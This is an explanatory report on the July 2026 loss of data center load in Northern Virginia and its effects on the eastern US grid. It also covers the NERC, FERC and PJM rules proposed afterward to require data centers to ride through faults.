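After the data centers disconnected from the grid, voltage rose too high. Automatic protection and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks and connecting reactors, which are coils that lower voltage. Nearby generators helped by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that supports voltage without delivering energy. According to Dominion, a generator close to the data centers absorbed 266 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and one farther away absorbed 150.

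Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million power-quality sensors, recorded the same sequence of deep voltage dips followed by voltage above normal. The large deviations stayed mostly in Northern Virginia and Maryland, but small rises reached the far western edge of the Eastern Interconnection. The company's chief executive, Bob Marshall, said customers in Northern Virginia heard noises from their air conditioners and refrigerators. The company estimates that the event affected 238 million people, most of them only through a slight change in frequency that a sensor could detect.

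### Area control error and the surplus power

After the first loss, PJM's power plants were producing far more than its customers used. Grid operators track this kind of mismatch with area control error (ACE), which compares the power a region sends to its neighbors with the power it has agreed to send, and then corrects for frequency:

$$\text{ACE} = (\text{actual net exports} - \text{scheduled net exports}) + B \times (f - 60)$$

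Here f is the grid's frequency, and B is how many megawatts the region should adjust for each hertz of deviation. When frequency rises, a region's generators automatically reduce their output a little, which hides part of its surplus. The second term adds that part back. A positive ACE means the region is producing too much.

PJM's area control error (ACE) went from −246 megawatts at 7:55:45 to +3,928 a minute later. Its net exports rose from 2,119 megawatts at 7:56:15 to 5,304 at 7:56:45, an increase of 3,185 megawatts, or about 84 percent of the drop in PJM's demand. Neighboring regions therefore took most of the surplus at first, while PJM's own generators had cut their output by only about 600 megawatts. The split is approximate because the demand and export readings start at different moments. Texas could export almost none of such a surplus because its connections to other grids are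 small.

PJM then ordered power plants to produce less. Its ACE returned within the limit set by a NERC standard in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. The limit permits some imbalance, but less as frequency moves farther from 60 Hz. Meeting it shows that PJM's imbalance was no longer excessive, but ACE doesn't measure voltage in Northern Virginia.

The customers brought their load back within 30 minutes, so PJM soon needed the generation it had just cut. If the load returned evenly over half an hour, demand rose by about 2 megawatts per second, much more slowly than the nearly 19 megawatts per second estimated for the June 2025 event.

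### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the loss range from 3,000 to more than 4,000 megawatts.

| Loss (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|
| More than 3,000 | PJM operating data reported on the day |
| 3,779 | Demand across PJM, which fell from 99,984 to 96,205 |
| 3,869 | Demand in Dominion's zone, which fell from 17,448 to 13,579 |
| 4,069 | The two losses in Dominion's timeline added together |

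The Reuters article *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) gave the lowest figure. It was published within hours of the event, before PJM had identified a cause. The figure is close to the size of the first loss alone, which may be all that the early data captured. Texas RE was still citing roughly 3,000 megawatts in August.

The totals for PJM and for Dominion's zone differ by 90 megawatts. Demand usually climbs on a July morning, and a rise of about 0.11 percent elsewhere in PJM would explain the gap. The sum of the two losses is larger than either total, possibly because some sites returned to the grid after the first loss and before the second. The best estimate of how much demand was missing at one time is therefore about 3,800 to 3,900 megawatts.

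PJM's data show demand reaching its low at 7:56:45, but Dominion puts the second loss 55 seconds later. By Dominion's count, demand had fallen by only 2,970 megawatts at 7:56:45, about 800 less than PJM's data show. Either the two sets of readings are not synchronized, or the first loss was larger than 2,970 megawatts and part of that demand returned before the second loss. The slides don't show which explanation is correct, and the answer matters for determining what caused the second loss.

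Dominion says the lost load came from its Loudoun County and Prince William County clusters, whose maximum demands add up to about 6,430 megawatts. The clusters could not have been drawing more than that, so they lost at least about 59 percent of their demand.

### Did dip counters cause the loss?

The line's controls repeated the reclosing sequence of July 2024 almost to the second. A site that switches to backup power after three dips in a minute would have switched at 07:56:25. Dominion recorded the first loss eight seconds later, just after the fourth dip.

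PJM's export data also fit this explanation. At 7:56:15, after the first two dips, exports had not yet jumped, so most of the load was apparently still on the grid. It disconnected over the next 30 seconds, during which the third and fourth dips occurred. The eight-second delay is a weak objection, because measurements can take several seconds to reach a control room and some sites may disconnect after four dips instead of three. A few sites may also have switched briefly to batteries at the first dips, which would explain why capacitor banks disconnected at 7:56:10, more than 20 seconds before the recorded loss.

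The slow return also suggests that many sites had started their generators, because sites that had used their batteries only during the dips would normally have come back within seconds. The load returned within 30 minutes, which was still much quicker than in 2024, when load stayed off the grid for hours.

But the 100-millisecond threshold that some Virginia sites adopted after February 2025 should have excluded all six dips, since none lasted more than about 50 milliseconds. If counters caused most of the loss, many data centers must still have been using older or stricter settings. If most sites had already changed their settings, something else moved the load to backup power. Either explanation weakens Tinjum's claim of a great reduction in load transfers, at least as a description of what Virginia could expect from the next fault.

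The sites' performance on July 22 would also fall short of Dominion's own connection requirements. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that Dominion's requirement covers at least six reclosing attempts. The July sequence had three, with dips no longer than those the requirement covers. The August findings don't show how many of the sites that left the grid were subject to this requirement.

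Those findings attribute the transfer to "voltage ride-through performance" and do not mention counters. PJM and Dominion were still reviewing the event at the time, so the role of counters is inferred from the timing and remains unconfirmed.

PJM instead attributes the second loss to the high voltage that followed the first. This is plausible because a UPS has an upper voltage limit as well as a lower one. But Dominion's timestamps put the second loss 67 seconds after the first, which is a long time for a UPS to take to respond to high voltage. The second loss came only 10 seconds after the last failed reclosing, so the final two dips may have contributed. If PJM's timestamps are right, nearly all the load had disconnected before those dips, and high voltage is the better explanation.

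### How much demand moves the eastern grid

Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Together with the size of the loss, this makes it possible to estimate how many megawatts it takes to move the Eastern Interconnection by 0.1 Hz:

$$\text{megawatts per 0.1 Hz} = \frac{0.1 \times \text{demand lost}}{\text{peak frequency} - \text{starting frequency}}$$

Both inputs are approximate. PJM's chart, which has a scale from 59.96 to 60.10 Hz, gives a number only for the peak frequency. Ting Labs describes the frequency just before the event as close to 60 Hz, so a starting frequency between 59.98 and 60.02 Hz is reasonable. PJM puts the peak at 07:56, when the lost demand was 2,970 megawatts according to Dominion's timeline and up to 3,779 according to PJM's data.

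| Starting frequency (Hz) | Rise (Hz) | MW per 0.1 Hz if 2,970 MW had left | MW per 0.1 Hz if 3,779 MW had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.98 | 0.112 | 2,650 | 3,370 |
| 60.00 | 0.092 | 3,230 | 4,110 |
| 60.02 | 0.072 | 4,130 | 5,250 |

The middle row gives roughly 3,200 to 4,100 megawatts per 0.1 Hz. The July 2024 loss of about 1,500 megawatts points to the lower end. It raised frequency to 60.047 Hz, which works out to about 3,200 megawatts per 0.1 Hz if frequency also started at 60 Hz in that event.

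On this basis, a sudden drop of 500 megawatts, the swing that Shannon Miller described to Bloomberg, would raise frequency by 0.012 to 0.016 Hz. The range across the whole table is about 0.01 to 0.02 Hz. That is comparable to the eastern grid's ordinary fluctuations, and six to eight such sites would have to drop at the same moment to match the loss on July 22.

A calculation that includes only inertia gives a similar result for a site that switches between 1,000 and 500 megawatts every two seconds. Its demand is always 250 megawatts above or below its average. With the round numbers used earlier for the Eastern Interconnection, 400 gigawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds, frequency would change by 60 × 0.25 ÷ (2 × 4 × 400), or about 0.005 Hz per second. It would move about 0.01 Hz over two seconds before reversing.

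The scaling from July 22 is less reliable for a lasting drop. Many governors do not respond to deviations smaller than about 0.036 Hz, so they would have responded on July 22 but might not after a loss of 500 megawatts. Frequency could then change more than the proportional estimate. The response also varies with the season and the hour, because different generators are running.

Both calculations treat the eastern grid as a single generator, so they can't show what happens to voltage near the site. On July 22, frequency rose by only about 0.15 percent, but voltage in Northern Virginia rose enough that PJM blames it for another 1,099 megawatts of lost load. The calculations also leave out resonance, which could make a repeated 500-megawatt swing far more disruptive on distant lines than a single drop. The estimate is good evidence that a single one-gigawatt site won't upset the balance of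 supply and demand across the East, but it provides little evidence about the oscillations that worried Sreemant Roy.

### How close the grid came to failure

PJM's description of the event became less reassuring over the summer. On July 22, it reported no impacts on reliability. In August, it said there had been no "significant" impacts but acknowledged large swings in voltage and frequency. On September 10, PJM (2026) wrote that there had been no "unresolvable" impacts and quoted David Souder, its executive director of system operations, who had told a committee two days earlier, "This type of operation is unsustainable and needs to be addressed."

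The measurements were the same in July and September, but PJM's aim in July was to reassure the public during an unexplained disturbance, while in September it was proposing ride-through requirements for data centers.

Outside PJM, the most alarming description came from Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026), a gas-industry newsletter article whose headline says the data centers "nearly crashed the grid on purpose". The "on purpose" is wrong, since automatic protection moved the load. Bob Marshall called the disturbance "a massive event", but his company's analysis has a section titled "The grid worked" and stresses that there was no cascading blackout. Texas RE says only that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal. Frequency took close to ten minutes to recover, compared with about four after the July 2024 loss.

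Frequency stayed well below a dangerous level. If the response stayed proportional, it would take a loss of roughly 13,000 to 16,000 megawatts of demand in the East to reach ERCOT's limit of 60.4 Hz. Even if both Northern Virginia clusters had disconnected at their maximum demand, frequency would have peaked at about 60.2 Hz by the same calculation. In Texas, a loss of 3,800 megawatts would have exceeded what ERCOT estimates its grid can withstand, which it put at 2,600 megawatts in 2025 and revised to 3,200 in 2026.

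It is much harder to tell how close voltage came to a dangerous level. The slides plot voltage at many substations but don't state a peak. PJM's chart for six 230-kilovolt substations has a scale that ends at 244 kilovolts, about 6 percent above nominal. A peak near that level would be similar to the one in July 2024. None of the six substations is in Loudoun County, and voltage was probably higher near the sites that disconnected.

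The second loss is the best reason to take the event more seriously than the frequency suggests. If high voltage caused it, the grid went through one round of a cascade in which data centers disconnected, voltage rose, and more data centers disconnected. The second loss was 37 percent as large as the first. If each further loss had been 37 percent as large as the one before, the total would have stopped at about 4,700 megawatts. If each loss had caused another of equal size, the losses would have continued until no sensitive sites remained. The losses stopped after the second, as capacitor banks disconnected and voltage fell. The findings do not show how much higher voltage would have had to rise to cause a third.

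PJM and Dominion do not report any power plant tripping, any generator falling out of step or any ordinary customers losing power. Without such evidence, "near miss" is too strong a term for the Eastern Interconnection as a whole, but the published data are too limited to rule out a near miss on the local network in Northern Virginia.

Mike Bryson of PJM had asked about losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts, and this loss also provides a partial answer. Blunt and Hiller had written that the earlier losses, each under 2,000 megawatts, were not enough to create a crisis for PJM. The grid has now absorbed about twice that, but on a summer morning with almost 100 gigawatts of demand in PJM, when many large generators were running and could reduce their output. On a mild night, fewer generators would be running, and some would already be close to their minimum output.

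Brandon Owens, who runs a data platform on energy and AI, accepts that the event did not affect reliability but calls it a "harbinger". He points to Ireland, where grid operators documented four large losses of data center demand that grew from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 in May 2025. Virginia's losses have grown less steadily, with two smaller ones in the spring of 2025, but the trend he describes is a better reason for concern than the state of the grid on July 22.

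### The failed connection and a later fault

According to Dominion, the line apparently broke because workers had not tightened the bolts on a connection to the correct torque, so the sleeve overheated and the wire came loose. Dominion inspected the line's remaining bolts, X-rayed the sleeves on the other phases, and found no further problems. It planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September. The slides list that analysis under the failed equipment, so it may explain little about why the data centers dropped off the grid.

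Better maintenance could prevent this failure, but lightning, trees and worn parts will keep causing similar faults. Souder described July 22 as the third measurable event in two years. It would be the fifth if his count included the two smaller losses of May and June 2025.

Another Dominion transmission line tripped on September 17, just before 9:30 p.m. ARLnow's *Dominion investigating tripped transmission line after flashes, booms and flickering lights* (2026) describes two flashes and loud booms across Northern Virginia. The flickering does not show whether data centers disconnected from the grid again, because any nearby fault can make lights flicker.

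## The May 2026 alert and the first binding US rules

No federal standard required data centers to stay connected when about 3,800 megawatts of them disconnected from the grid in Virginia on July 22, 2026. NERC had issued its Level 3 alert on computational loads eleven weeks earlier, but only to grid companies. They had to respond to the alert but faced no penalty for not taking the recommended actions. By the end of November, NERC and PJM had each proposed binding requirements to FERC. NERC is leaving rules on ride-through, which means staying connected during grid disturbances, until 2027. PJM wants its own ride-through requirements to take effect on January 16 of that year.

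### The seven Essential Actions

NERC sent the alert on May 4 to transmission owners, two kinds of grid planner and three kinds of grid operator. Recipients had to acknowledge it by May 11 and answer its questions by August 3. The alert states that it "does not create a mandatory obligation" to take its seven Essential Actions, although NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes them as steps that recipients "must implement".

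In a paper for its board, NERC (2026) wrote that it intended the alert as a stopgap while it updated its registration criteria and standards. A guideline that NERC published three days before the alert does address data center companies and equipment makers, but it is also voluntary.

In its July update, NERC attributes the alert to sudden reductions in load and significant oscillations. Both can develop within seconds, leaving operators little time to react. Most of the seven actions are relevant to both, although NERC does not group them by type of disturbance.

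| Essential Action | Who should act | Relevance to power swings | Relevance to load loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data for load models | Planners and transmission owners | Ramp rates and type of computing | UPS and protection settings, reconnection times |
| 2. Study the grid with these loads | Planners | Areas prone to instability | How much load one fault could remove |
| 3. Review a site after major changes | Planners | Conversion to AI training | Growth and new settings |
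| 4. Test sites as they enter service | Transmission owners | Tests at full load | Checks of protection, small voltage changes |
| 5. Prevent load loss from ordinary faults | Planners and transmission owners | None | Main purpose |
| 6. Install fault recorders | Transmission owners | Recordings of oscillations | Recordings of disconnections |
| 7. Set up communication with sites | Grid operators | Orders to a site that is oscillating | Coordination of the return to the grid |

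The most useful data in the first action for assessing power swings are a site's maximum ramp rate and type of computing. NERC asks for the ramp rate in megawatts per minute, which shows how fast demand can change but not how often. Planners therefore can't use it to identify repeating swings that might excite a resonance. If the type of computing is AI training, they have a reason to ask for more detail.

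The fifth action comes closest to preventing a repeat of the Virginia losses, but its main part does not cover them. In that part, NERC asks planners and transmission owners to change the grid so that computational customers do not lose supply when a fault is cleared normally, unless they are connected to the faulted equipment. This excludes "customer-initiated load reductions", NERC's term for cases like Virginia's, in which the data centers' own controls take the load off the grid. For those, NERC asks transmission owners to work with customers "where possible" to improve ride-through, up to the limits of the equipment.

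The second action does include these reductions. Planners should identify the faults that could remove too much computational load and tell grid operators how many megawatts they should expect to lose, but this study would not by itself prevent the loss.

The startup tests would detect some problems better than others. The Texas oscillation appeared only at high demand, so a test at full load might have revealed it before the site entered regular service. For the voltage test, NERC suggests raising and lowering the voltage by at least 10 percent where possible. The Virginia dips of July 2024 were far deeper than 10 percent, so a site could pass the test and still disconnect during a real fault.

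Communication is similarly limited because an operator can't telephone dozens of data centers in the seconds between a fault and their disconnection. A call could help afterward, when the operator needs the load to return gradually, or during an oscillation that lasts for hours.

### What the answers can show

NERC asked recipients 33 questions, most of them multiple choice. Recipients had to rate the work each action would take as low, significant or "cumbersome", and say whether they already carried it out, planned to, or had no plans to. Those with plans had to give a date of 2026, 2027, 2028 or later.

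NERC must give FERC an anonymized report on the answers to the May 2026 alert. It published its summary of the September 2025 alert about two months after the deadline for replies, but updates from ERCOT and PJM between August and November mention no results from the May alert. The answers will be weak evidence of how well data centers ride through faults because they describe the grid companies' procedures. A utility may answer "yes" to every question about its practices without knowing whether a particular site's UPS will switch back to grid power after a fault.

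### FERC's order of July 16

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the order in docket RD26-7-000, set deadlines for binding rules. It required NERC to file the first standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. FERC also expected the new registration criteria by December 31, 2026.

The December deadline was originally NERC's own. In March, NERC told FERC that it intended to file its first standards by the end of the year and more in 2027. FERC supported this plan but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC issued the order six days before the large Virginia loss, so that event can't have prompted it.

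*FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) points out that the order does not immediately set requirements for the loads themselves. Unlike the alert, however, a standard is enforceable by both NERC and FERC once FERC approves it.

FERC justified the urgency by writing that computational loads had "caused or contributed to the instability of the Bulk-Power System" in several disturbances. That claim goes further than one of the documents FERC cites, NERC's review of the July 2024 loss, which concluded that neither voltage nor frequency had risen enough to threaten reliability. FERC also points to the growth of these loads, which is a better argument for acting early.

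NERC's standards committee authorized the initial request for the drafting work, called Project 2026-02, on March 18, and drafting began in May. NERC had planned a 45-day comment period on the draft standards but allowed 30 days, from August 19 to September 18. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that by October 15 the standards had passed their final ballot and needed approval from NERC's board and from FERC. The board's decision was scheduled for December, but *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

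### Who would have to register

NERC can enforce standards only against organizations on its register, which has never had a category for data centers. Its first proposal, in April, was to add a single category called "Computational Load Entity". Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* gives the thresholds as 20 megawatts, a 60-kilovolt connection, and more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment.

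After receiving comments, NERC (2026) published a new version on August 19 with two categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. It also raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, and Walton gives the same figures for the standards that passed the final ballot. In *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation to an ERCOT working group, Meier (2026) explains that a site may reach the threshold through one or more points of connection. A campus therefore can't avoid registration just by dividing its supply among several lines. The August definition also covers only sites that primarily contain computing infrastructure, which would exclude a factory with a small server room.

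The higher threshold exempts smaller companies, but their sites can also contribute to a large loss of load. Five separately owned 40-megawatt data centers near the same substation could drop 200 megawatts together, and none of them would have to register.

Separate categories for owners and operators help when one company owns a site and another runs it. But under the August definitions, it is unclear who would be responsible for a tenant's UPS, which may determine whether the site stays connected to the grid.

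### What the first standards cover

The August drafts contain three standards. The first, CLO-001, covers connection studies and the data behind load models. Owners would have to supply the share of computing equipment, the expected use or behavior of that equipment, and their settings for tripping, ride-through and recovery. They would have to update the data at least every 13 months, and sooner after major changes.

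This addresses one cause of the poor models NERC found, because owners would have to provide the information. The drafts let each regional planner define which changes count as major. If a planner's definition omitted UPS settings, a site could change them a month after its annual update and leave the model wrong until the next one.

Owners would also have to document that the model's settings match the equipment in service. This check does not test whether the model reproduces the site's response to a real fault. NERC's large loads working group planned separate proposals for checking models against real events and for studying the simultaneous loss of many sites. Meier warned that the start of this work was uncertain because NERC planned to retire the committee that authorizes new standards projects.

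CLO-002 would require owners to follow the grid operator's operating instructions and provide the data it needs to run the grid. The site's operator and the grid operator would need a way to speak directly. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, told FERC in October that PJM already works with companies it can rely on to follow instructions and will need the same from data centers. *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026), an article on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines, summarizes his testimony.

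The third standard, CLO-003, requires fault recorders with synchronized clocks at the main transformers that supply a site, and a process for setting the site's protection. Synchronized recordings could have resolved the conflict between PJM's and Dominion's timestamps for July 22 and so established the cause of the second loss. Recorders at each site could have shown when it disconnected and the voltage at that moment.

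### Why ride-through waits until 2027

None of the three drafts would have required a Virginia data center to stay connected on July 22. The drafters chose measures that would make the most difference and that they could finish in 2026. They borrowed language from existing standards and left out technical details that were still changing or might need to vary by region. A ride-through standard depends on such details, including how deep a voltage dip a site must withstand, how quickly its demand must return and whether the limits apply to cooling as well as servers.

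NERC's working group had made more progress on these questions than the schedule suggests. It drafted a white paper on how large loads should perform during disturbances and took comments until August 28. Meier reports that the paper recommends one set of voltage requirements for the whole country, based on ERCOT's rule "with modifications", and separate frequency requirements for each interconnection. The division makes sense because a short circuit can cause a similar voltage dip near a data center in Texas or Virginia, but the same loss of load moves frequency much farther in Texas.

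Meier does not list the working group's proposed changes to ERCOT's voltage curve or to its two-second limit for demand to recover. For Virginia, ERCOT's restriction on dip counters matters as much as the curve.

The white paper is only a recommendation, so the working group also drafted a formal request for a standard. The proposed scope covers voltage and frequency ride-through, the recovery of demand after a fault, the current a site may draw during a fault, and the ability to withstand rapid changes in frequency. If a large loss of load made frequency rise too fast and a data center disconnected in response, the loss would grow.

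The request leaves open how to treat existing sites, but suggests different requirements and dates for those that already operate or have signed connection agreements. It also asks the drafters to reconcile a data center's obligations with those of a power plant that shares its grid connection. Both may have to ride through the same fault, and if the generator shut down while the data center stayed connected, the grid would have to supply the whole site.

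Meier wrote that FERC and NERC's board wanted this standard as soon as possible. The working group was due to vote on August 20 on sending the request to a NERC technical committee, which would decide whether to publish it for comment. Drafting, balloting and FERC's review would still have to follow.

### Ramps and oscillations

The national drafts that Meier describes set no limit on how fast a data center's demand may change or how much it may oscillate. The closest provision, in CLO-001, requires owners to describe the expected behavior of their computing equipment. Federal rule-writers have therefore given less attention to power swings, the mechanism in Malik's Bloomberg article, than to load loss, although NERC cited oscillations as one reason for the May alert.

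In a separate order on June 18, FERC raised a concern that PJM's tariff, which sets the terms of transmission service, "does not specify ramp rate or ride-through requirements" for large loads. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that PJM's November filing covers ride-through and leaves ramp rates for later.

One reason to deal with load loss first is that the losses have been far larger than the recorded oscillations. Another is that a ride-through curve can apply to almost any site, while a sensible oscillation limit depends heavily on frequency and location. Even so, PSEG Long Island already has an oscillation limit, and ERCOT has proposed one. Until a regional or national limit exists, protection against oscillations elsewhere will depend mostly on each utility's connection agreements and on data center owners' interest in protecting their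 own equipment.

### PJM's proposal

PJM presented its planned ride-through requirements to members on September 8 and filed them with FERC on November 16. They would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more, to match the threshold in NERC's drafts. A new site would have to show that it complies before it could connect and operate. An existing site would have a year to do so, starting from the effective date or the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. If FERC accepts PJM's proposed effective date, sites already running would have until January 16, 2028.

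| Rule | Size of site covered | Ride-through | Existing sites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's NOGRR 282 | 75 MW or more | Required | Most are exempt | In force since August 1 |
| PJM's tariff change | 50 MW or more | Required | One year to comply | Submitted to FERC |
| NERC's first standards | 50 MW or more, at 100 kV or higher | Not required | New connection study only after a major change | Submitted to FERC |
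| NERC's later standards | Not settled | Planned | Possible separate dates and requirements | Drafting to continue in 2027 |

PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computational load, and the data centers that disconnected on July 22 were all existing sites. A rule that applied only to new sites would have left PJM exposed to another loss of the same size. PJM expects up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030, so the requirements for new sites will eventually matter more.

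PJM relies heavily on the July event in its filing. It said in its announcement that the requirements would have "mitigated the impacts" if data centers had already been following them. That is plausible, because the faults cleared normally and the dips were short. But Dominion already had its own ride-through requirement, which may not have applied to every site, and the load still disconnected. Whether the new rule works will depend on how PJM tests the sites as well as on the ride-through curve it adopts.

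The announcement also calls the July loss and earlier ones "serious threats" to reliability and safety. This wording is stronger than PJM's in September, but PJM has published no new measurement that explains the change.

### Disputes over authority, existing sites and cost

The Texas dispute over whether a grid organization's rules can bind retail customers is likely to recur at the federal level. NERC has a stronger position because the federal law behind its standards applies to users of the bulk power system as well as to its owners and operators. But states regulate retail service, and FERC's July order does not address when a data center that buys power from a local utility becomes a user of the bulk power system. NERC's draft definition partly addresses this by covering only sites supplied through equipment connected to that system.

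PJM's rule, by contrast, would be part of its tariff. FERC's June order refers to requirements for the "transmission customer taking transmission service on behalf of the large load", which may be a utility rather than the data center. But PJM's proposal places requirements on the site. A utility could reasonably ask what happens if PJM holds it responsible for a UPS it does not own and can't adjust.

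Registration would also bring legal risks that most data center companies have not faced. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns of the work needed to comply with NERC's standards and a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC. It addressed the April draft, and the higher threshold has since excluded some smaller sites. The objection still applies to larger ones, although FERC and PJM say voluntary measures have lacked this enforceability.

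Existing sites are the hardest practical problem. PJM's one-year deadline would suit buildings that need only new settings, but according to Savalia of Amazon Web Services, others need years of redesign or can't comply at all. PJM's engineers said in September that they would work with existing facilities on a transition plan, and Pilong argued in October that enforceable requirements must cover both existing and new loads. PJM has the stronger argument about the risk, but Savalia's account suggests that PJM may have to grant exceptions or order some sites to limit their demand.

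Companies that build in several regions would benefit from one national standard, because ERCOT, PJM, the midwestern grid operator MISO and individual utilities such as Dominion and American Electric Power have all advanced their own requirements. PJM argues that its definition of a large load conforms to the one NERC is developing, and NERC's working group wants the drafters of a national standard to consider existing criteria. A site that meets the strictest local rule would probably meet a national one with few changes, but a company can't be sure until NERC sets the numbers.

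Under a uniform curve, one fault slightly worse than the standard could also disconnect all the sites at once if every owner set its equipment to trip just beyond the required limit. The standard should therefore be a minimum, with owners asked to ride through more severe dips if their equipment can, as NERC already recommends in its May alert.

Equipment makers are less worried about cost and delay than the data centers that would have to buy the equipment. Alan Cooper, chief executive of ON.energy, argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) that firm, predictable rules can protect reliability without slowing development. As evidence, he says the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to come online in November. ON.energy makes the UPS that the National Laboratory of the Rockies tested for ride-through, so stricter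 rules would help its business. The new facilities show that some developers can finance and build to the standard. They do not resolve the Texas miners' objection to the cost of batteries, because existing mines would have to add equipment that a new data center can include in its design.
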